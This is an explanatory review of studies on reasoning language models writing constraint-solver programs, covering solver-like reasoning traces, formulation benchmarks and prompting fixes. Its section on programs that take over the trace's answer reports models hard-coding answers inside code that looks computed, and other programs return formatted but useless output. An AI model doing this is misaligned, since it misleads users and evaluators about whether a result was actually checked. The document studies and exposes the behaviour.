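Solver-like text appeared in 85 percent of the traces and took up 24 percent of all reasoning tokens. DeepSeek spent an average of 6,123 of its 26,572 tokens on it, Qwen 3,788 of 15,310, and GPT-OSS 575 of 1,892. In 77 percent of all traces, the solver-like paragraphs contained a complete answer. On the visit-planning task, solver-like text rose from 3,873 tokens per trace for the smallest third of the problems to 10,971 for the largest third, growth that a formulation is supposed to avoid by leaving the search to software.

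The models solved more of the problem themselves when they had to write plain Python. The solver-like share of the trace was 20 percentage points higher in Python than in Z3 for visit planning, but 6 points higher for meetings and 3 for logic grids. For visit planning in Python, the model has to design a search through the possible orders of friends, whereas Z3 finds the order itself. On Blocksworld, the share was 16 points higher in Python than in PDDL, though the PDDL prompt also supplied a file with the starting state and goal, which may explain part of the difference.

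*A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, an earlier study with other models, found the same habit. Of the 160 whole traces it labeled by hand, fewer than three quarters of Qwen3's and fewer than half of DeepSeek-R1's were mainly about the code.

### Programs that take over the trace's answer

Most of this solving had no effect on the program. Of the 1,791 programs that produced output, 163, or about 9 percent, used something from the trace's answer. The table shows how they used it and how often each kind of program was correct when the trace's answer was wrong.

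| Kind of program | What it takes from the trace | Programs | Correct despite a wrong trace answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded | The whole answer | 47 | 0 of 19 |
| Partly fixed | Some decisions, such as the order of visits | 88 | 1 of 13 |
| Steered | A tie-break or search order chosen to reproduce the answer | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Independent | Nothing | 1,628 | 27 of 84 |

In one hard-coded case, GPT-OSS worked out in its trace when to leave Nob Hill, when to arrive at the Presidio and how long to meet a friend called Robert. Its program only prints the finished itinerary. The itinerary is correct, but no software checked it against Robert's availability or the travel times.

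Such programs can be hard to spot. In an example from *A Reality Check*, a function called `compute_itinerary` returns a hard-coded itinerary. It begins by defining the length of the trip and the number of days in Lyon, Bucharest and Porto, so it looks as if it will calculate one.

Checking only the output doesn't detect hard-coding, because a hard-coded program passes whenever the trace answer is correct. All 26 hard-coded programs with a correct trace answer passed. The study shows that a formulation can lose its guarantee through hard-coding, but 40 of the 47 cases came from GPT-OSS planning visits in Python, so it doesn't give a rate that would apply to other models and tasks.

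Agreement between trace and program is weaker confirmation than it seems. Of the 84 independent programs whose trace had a wrong answer, 37 printed the same wrong answer. The model may have misread a rule once and used that misreading in both the trace and the program. The judge may also have missed some subtle copying. In the largest check of the judge's program labels, a person agreed with 38 of 40, but only after seeing the judge's evidence, which makes agreement more likely.

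### Whether the extra solving helps

Amonkar and colleagues compared formulations of the same problem to separate the effect of solver-like behavior from the problem's difficulty. They found no detectable link between the amount of solving and accuracy, as a 10-point higher solver-like share was associated with a change in accuracy of only 0.7 points (95 percent confidence interval −1.1 to +2.2).

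But traces with no solver-like text led to a correct program 9 percentage points less often than the others, mainly because 25 percent of their programs crashed, compared with 12 percent. Working through a concrete case may help a model write code that runs.

The researchers also tried to suppress the behavior with two warnings, each illustrated with a wage calculation. The warnings cut the solver-like share of the trace from 20 percent to about 15 and left accuracy unchanged. GPT-OSS's hard-coded visit plans dropped from 40 to 0 with one warning and to 1 with the other. Its partly fixed programs for the same task rose from 11 to 15 with the first warning and fell to 7 with the second, so the model often still chose the order of visits in the trace and wrote it into the code.

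Hiding the values worked much better. The prompt replaces names, times and durations with placeholders such as Person1, T3 and D1, numbered in random order. The prompt still includes the fact that Person1 is busy from T3 to T2, and the model has to write that into the program, but the program receives the actual times only when it runs. This cut solver-like tokens by 97 percent, from 2,820 per problem to 78. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, though the interval from −0.5 to +5.9 includes zero.

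The largest gain was in GPT-OSS's Python programs for visit planning, where copying had been most common. Accuracy rose from 66 to 82 percent. For 13 of the 28 newly solved problems, the earlier program had copied something from the trace.

Placeholders don't always save tokens. GPT-OSS's reasoning became 31 percent shorter, but Qwen's became 54 percent longer and more than tripled in length on the meeting problems. Qwen's longest traces included reasoning about how its program should handle values hidden by the placeholders, such as a meeting that ends at midnight. The researchers tested placeholders only on meetings and visits, where the values are easy to separate from the rest of the text. With a looser request, someone would first have to decide which words are values, which is already part of formulating the problem.

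Giving the model five problems in one prompt was less successful. Solver-like tokens per problem fell by 62 percent, but nearly all other reasoning fell too. Accuracy dropped by 5.9 points, and by 15 to 26 points on logic grids.

### When formulating includes reasoning

These results make it harder to separate solving a problem from formulating it. When a model without reasoning training goes straight to the code, it leaves at least the written search to the solver. A reasoning model often reaches an answer in its chain of thought and then writes a formal statement of the same problem. A trial that compares the same reasoning model in both roles may therefore be comparing two replies that both contain a solution. The difference is whether the user receives that solution or a program's output. In these data, an independent program printed the exact answer from the chain of thought 88 percent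 of the time.

Reasoning also doesn't reliably produce better formulations. In *DCP-Bench-Open*, Michailidis, Tsouros and Guns (2025) had models state 164 combinatorial problems in CPMpy, a Python constraint library. Low reasoning effort substantially improved GPT-5.1's results, but gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 (tested with a separate thinking version) did roughly 5 to 10 percent worse with reasoning. These mixed results fit those for DeepSeek-V3.2 on Blocksworld, where thinking mode helped the model plan but lowered its score as a formalizer on large problems.

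The companies behind the leading closed models hide the full reasoning traces, so outsiders cannot tell how often these models solve a problem while formulating it. Outsiders can still test the program a model writes by changing the opening hours and travel times. If the program prints the same itinerary, it probably did not compute that itinerary from the data.

Michailidis and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 23 problems, each with several sets of data. The prompt included one set, and the program had to work on the others too. GPT-5.1's programs solved the visible set for 18 of the 23 problems, but all the sets for only 14. Some programs hard-coded the size of a list or the range of a number to match the visible set. This is a milder fault than printing a finished answer, but an evaluation with one set of data per problem would miss it too.

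### One solver, two modeling languages

*Formalize, Don't Optimize* avoids copied answers by design. Its benchmark contains 100 combinatorial problems with 4,577 sets of data, called instances. The problems include scheduling bus drivers, routing vehicles and designing combinatorial patterns. The model is given the data format and writes one program for all the instances of a problem, so it has no particular answer to copy.

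The researchers compared three targets for the formulations. In plain Python, the model writes the search itself. In Python with OR-Tools, it uses Python commands to state the variables and constraints for CP-SAT, a solver from Google. In MiniZinc, a language made for stating constraints, it writes a declarative description of the problem for the same solver. A model could revise its program up to four times if the program crashed, ran too slowly or returned the wrong format, so the procedure was not strictly one-shot. These checks didn't test whether the answer was correct.

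A program counts as returning a solution if it produces output in the required format within 256 seconds. The solution is correct only if a separate checker accepts it, which for an optimization problem requires it to be the best possible. The table gives the percentage of instances with a correct solution, followed by the percentage with any returned solution.

| Target | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
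|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | 63.4 / 78.1 | 60.6 / 70.8 | 29.1 / 47.8 |
| Python with OR-Tools | 70.2 / 78.6 | 71.6 / 81.6 | 43.9 / 52.3 |
| MiniZinc with OR-Tools | 52.2 / 56.5 | 54.4 / 58.8 | 30.0 / 33.8 |

The figures cover 2,565 of the 4,577 instances, because the researchers left out those that their reference solver couldn't settle in 256 seconds. The figures therefore provide little information about the hardest instances.

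Python with OR-Tools gave the most correct solutions for every model. MiniZinc scored 14 to 18 points lower with the same solver, so the difference must come largely from how well the models write each language. They probably write Python better because they have seen far more of it than MiniZinc in training.

Michailidis and colleagues found a similar gap for GPT-5.1, which got 37.8 percent of their problems right in MiniZinc, 68.9 percent with OR-Tools and 70.1 percent with CPMpy. They then had the model write ten programs per problem, chose the most common solution, and let the model check and revise the chosen program up to ten times. The scores rose to 73.2, 88.4 and 90.2 percent. The extra attempts closed about half of MiniZinc's gap but took much more computation. Not every model did better in Python. Qwen3-Coder, a model specialized in code, got 57.3 percent in MiniZinc and at most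 about 55.5 percent with OR-Tools.

In *A Reality Check*, plain Python beat Z3 code in 15 of 24 pairings of model and task. Writing the search by hand may work less well on combinatorial problems, which need a strong search, than on everyday schedules, where a simple loop is often enough. Some models also have trouble with Z3's commands. In Amonkar and colleagues' visit-planning task, 71 of Qwen's 100 Z3 programs produced no output, and such failures mostly came from calls to Z3 functions that don't exist.

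### Returned solutions that are wrong

A user without a checker can't tell which of a program's solutions are wrong. Of the solutions returned by GPT-5.3-Codex's programs, 81 percent were correct with plain Python, 89 percent with OR-Tools and 92 percent with MiniZinc. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 61, 84 and 89 percent.

Plain Python allows more ways to return a wrong answer than CP-SAT or MiniZinc, because a program can output whatever it has when it finishes. One problem is to fit squares together into a larger square. GPT-5.3-Codex's program searches for a limited number of steps and, if it finds nothing, returns a correctly formatted but useless answer with all the squares in the same corner. DeepSeek did something similar in a chess problem, with a comment in the code about hoping for the best. CP-SAT returns only values that satisfy the stated constraints, and MiniZinc also rejects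 models with certain errors before the search begins.

MiniZinc's lead on this measure is less certain than its low number of correct solutions. Its programs returned solutions for fewer instances, which may have been the easier ones. In an appendix to the paper, the share of wrong solutions for GPT-5.3-Codex is 12.5 percent with MiniZinc and 10.6 percent with OR-Tools. These figures conflict with the main results and would put OR-Tools ahead.

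When the model used a solver, nearly all the wrong solutions came from errors in how it had formulated the problem. The researchers traced 750 of these failures in the OR-Tools programs. In 38 percent, the model had left out part of a long description, though in the everyday scheduling problems, wrongly stated constraints were more common than missing ones. In 16 percent, the model had replaced the problem with a better-known one. For example, one task is to buy a list of goods in different cities at the lowest total cost, and the buyer may skip cities. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek both required a route through every city, as in the traveling salesman problem. Another 10 percent came from misread special values, such as when a fuel cost of 0 meant a free move and the model took it to mean no connection.

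The remaining 36 percent concerned how the answer was written. In a kidney exchange problem, all three models recorded an unmatched pair by linking it to itself, and the checker rejected this. The description hadn't specified how to record such a pair, so some of these answers may have been sensible solutions in an unexpected notation. The models probably made somewhat fewer reasoning errors than the scores suggest.

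Repairing a program that crashes can turn a visible failure into a hidden one. When Kimi K2 checked its CPMpy programs once, the number that crashed or had similar errors fell from 37 to 16, but the number that ran and gave a wrong solution or none rose from 17 to 31, and only about seven more programs were correct.

### Asking for a faster search

*Formalize, Don't Optimize* repeated the whole experiment with a prompt that also asked for efficiency. The prompt suggested standard techniques such as tighter limits on variables, extra constraints that rule out duplicate solutions, and a better order for trying values. For GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini, the percentage of instances with a correct solution and the share of returned solutions that were correct changed by at most 3.6 points. DeepSeek's OR-Tools programs returned slightly more solutions, 53.8 percent instead of 52.3, but correct solutions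 fell from 43.9 to 36.5 percent.

The programs mostly didn't get faster, either. In plain Python and OR-Tools, typical speed was about the same with both prompts. Of the instances that both versions solved, 40 to 63 percent took longer with the efficient version.

A shortcut can lower correctness because it often depends on a claim that the language model hasn't proved. In one problem, a bus company wants to cover its work with as few driver shifts as possible, and the data include a lower bound on that number. GPT-5.3-Codex's efficient MiniZinc model treated the bound as the minimum and required a schedule with exactly that many shifts. If the bound is 7 and the best schedule needs 8, no such schedule exists. Accuracy on this problem fell from 75 to 8.3 percent.

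In plain Python, the usual mistake was giving up complete search. For example, one task is to fill a square with numbers so that the sums of its lines are all different and consecutive. GPT-5.3-Codex's first program tried every arrangement for small squares and used random swaps for larger ones. The efficient version dropped the complete search and made most of its swaps in lines that looked wrong, so it could get stuck near a bad arrangement. Accuracy fell from 82.6 to 8.7 percent.

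Extra constraints can lower accuracy even when they are logically sound, because the solver has to process them. For a puzzle about connecting pairs of numbers on a grid, GPT-5.3-Codex expanded a 40-line MiniZinc model to 156 lines. The expanded model was too large for the solver to load in time on most instances, and accuracy fell from 100 percent to zero.

Some shortcuts did work. For a knight's tour, in which a chess knight visits every square once and returns to the start, GPT-5.3-Codex's program built a tour with a well-known rule of thumb, then fixed the solver's variables to it. Accuracy rose from 6.7 to 56.7 percent. Fixing the variables was safe because the tour was valid, but fixing them to a bad guess would exclude every correct solution. OR-Tools also accepts a guess as a hint that the solver can abandon, so a bad hint can slow the search but doesn't rule out any solutions.

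GPT-5.3-Codex was also more likely than DeepSeek to use features built into the solver. MiniZinc has a ready-made constraint for routes that form a circuit. On the five problems where GPT-5.3-Codex used it, solving was typically 5.5 times faster, with no clear loss of accuracy on any of them. DeepSeek more often wrote its own random restarts and step limits.

Revision seldom removed a faulty shortcut, because the feedback covered crashes, bad formats and slow runs but not wrong answers. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* recommends using the model mainly to state the variables, constraints and goal, and checking any search shortcut separately. One way to check is to keep a plain version without the shortcut and run both versions on small instances. In the bus problem, the plain version would find a schedule with 8 shifts where the fast one reports that none exists.
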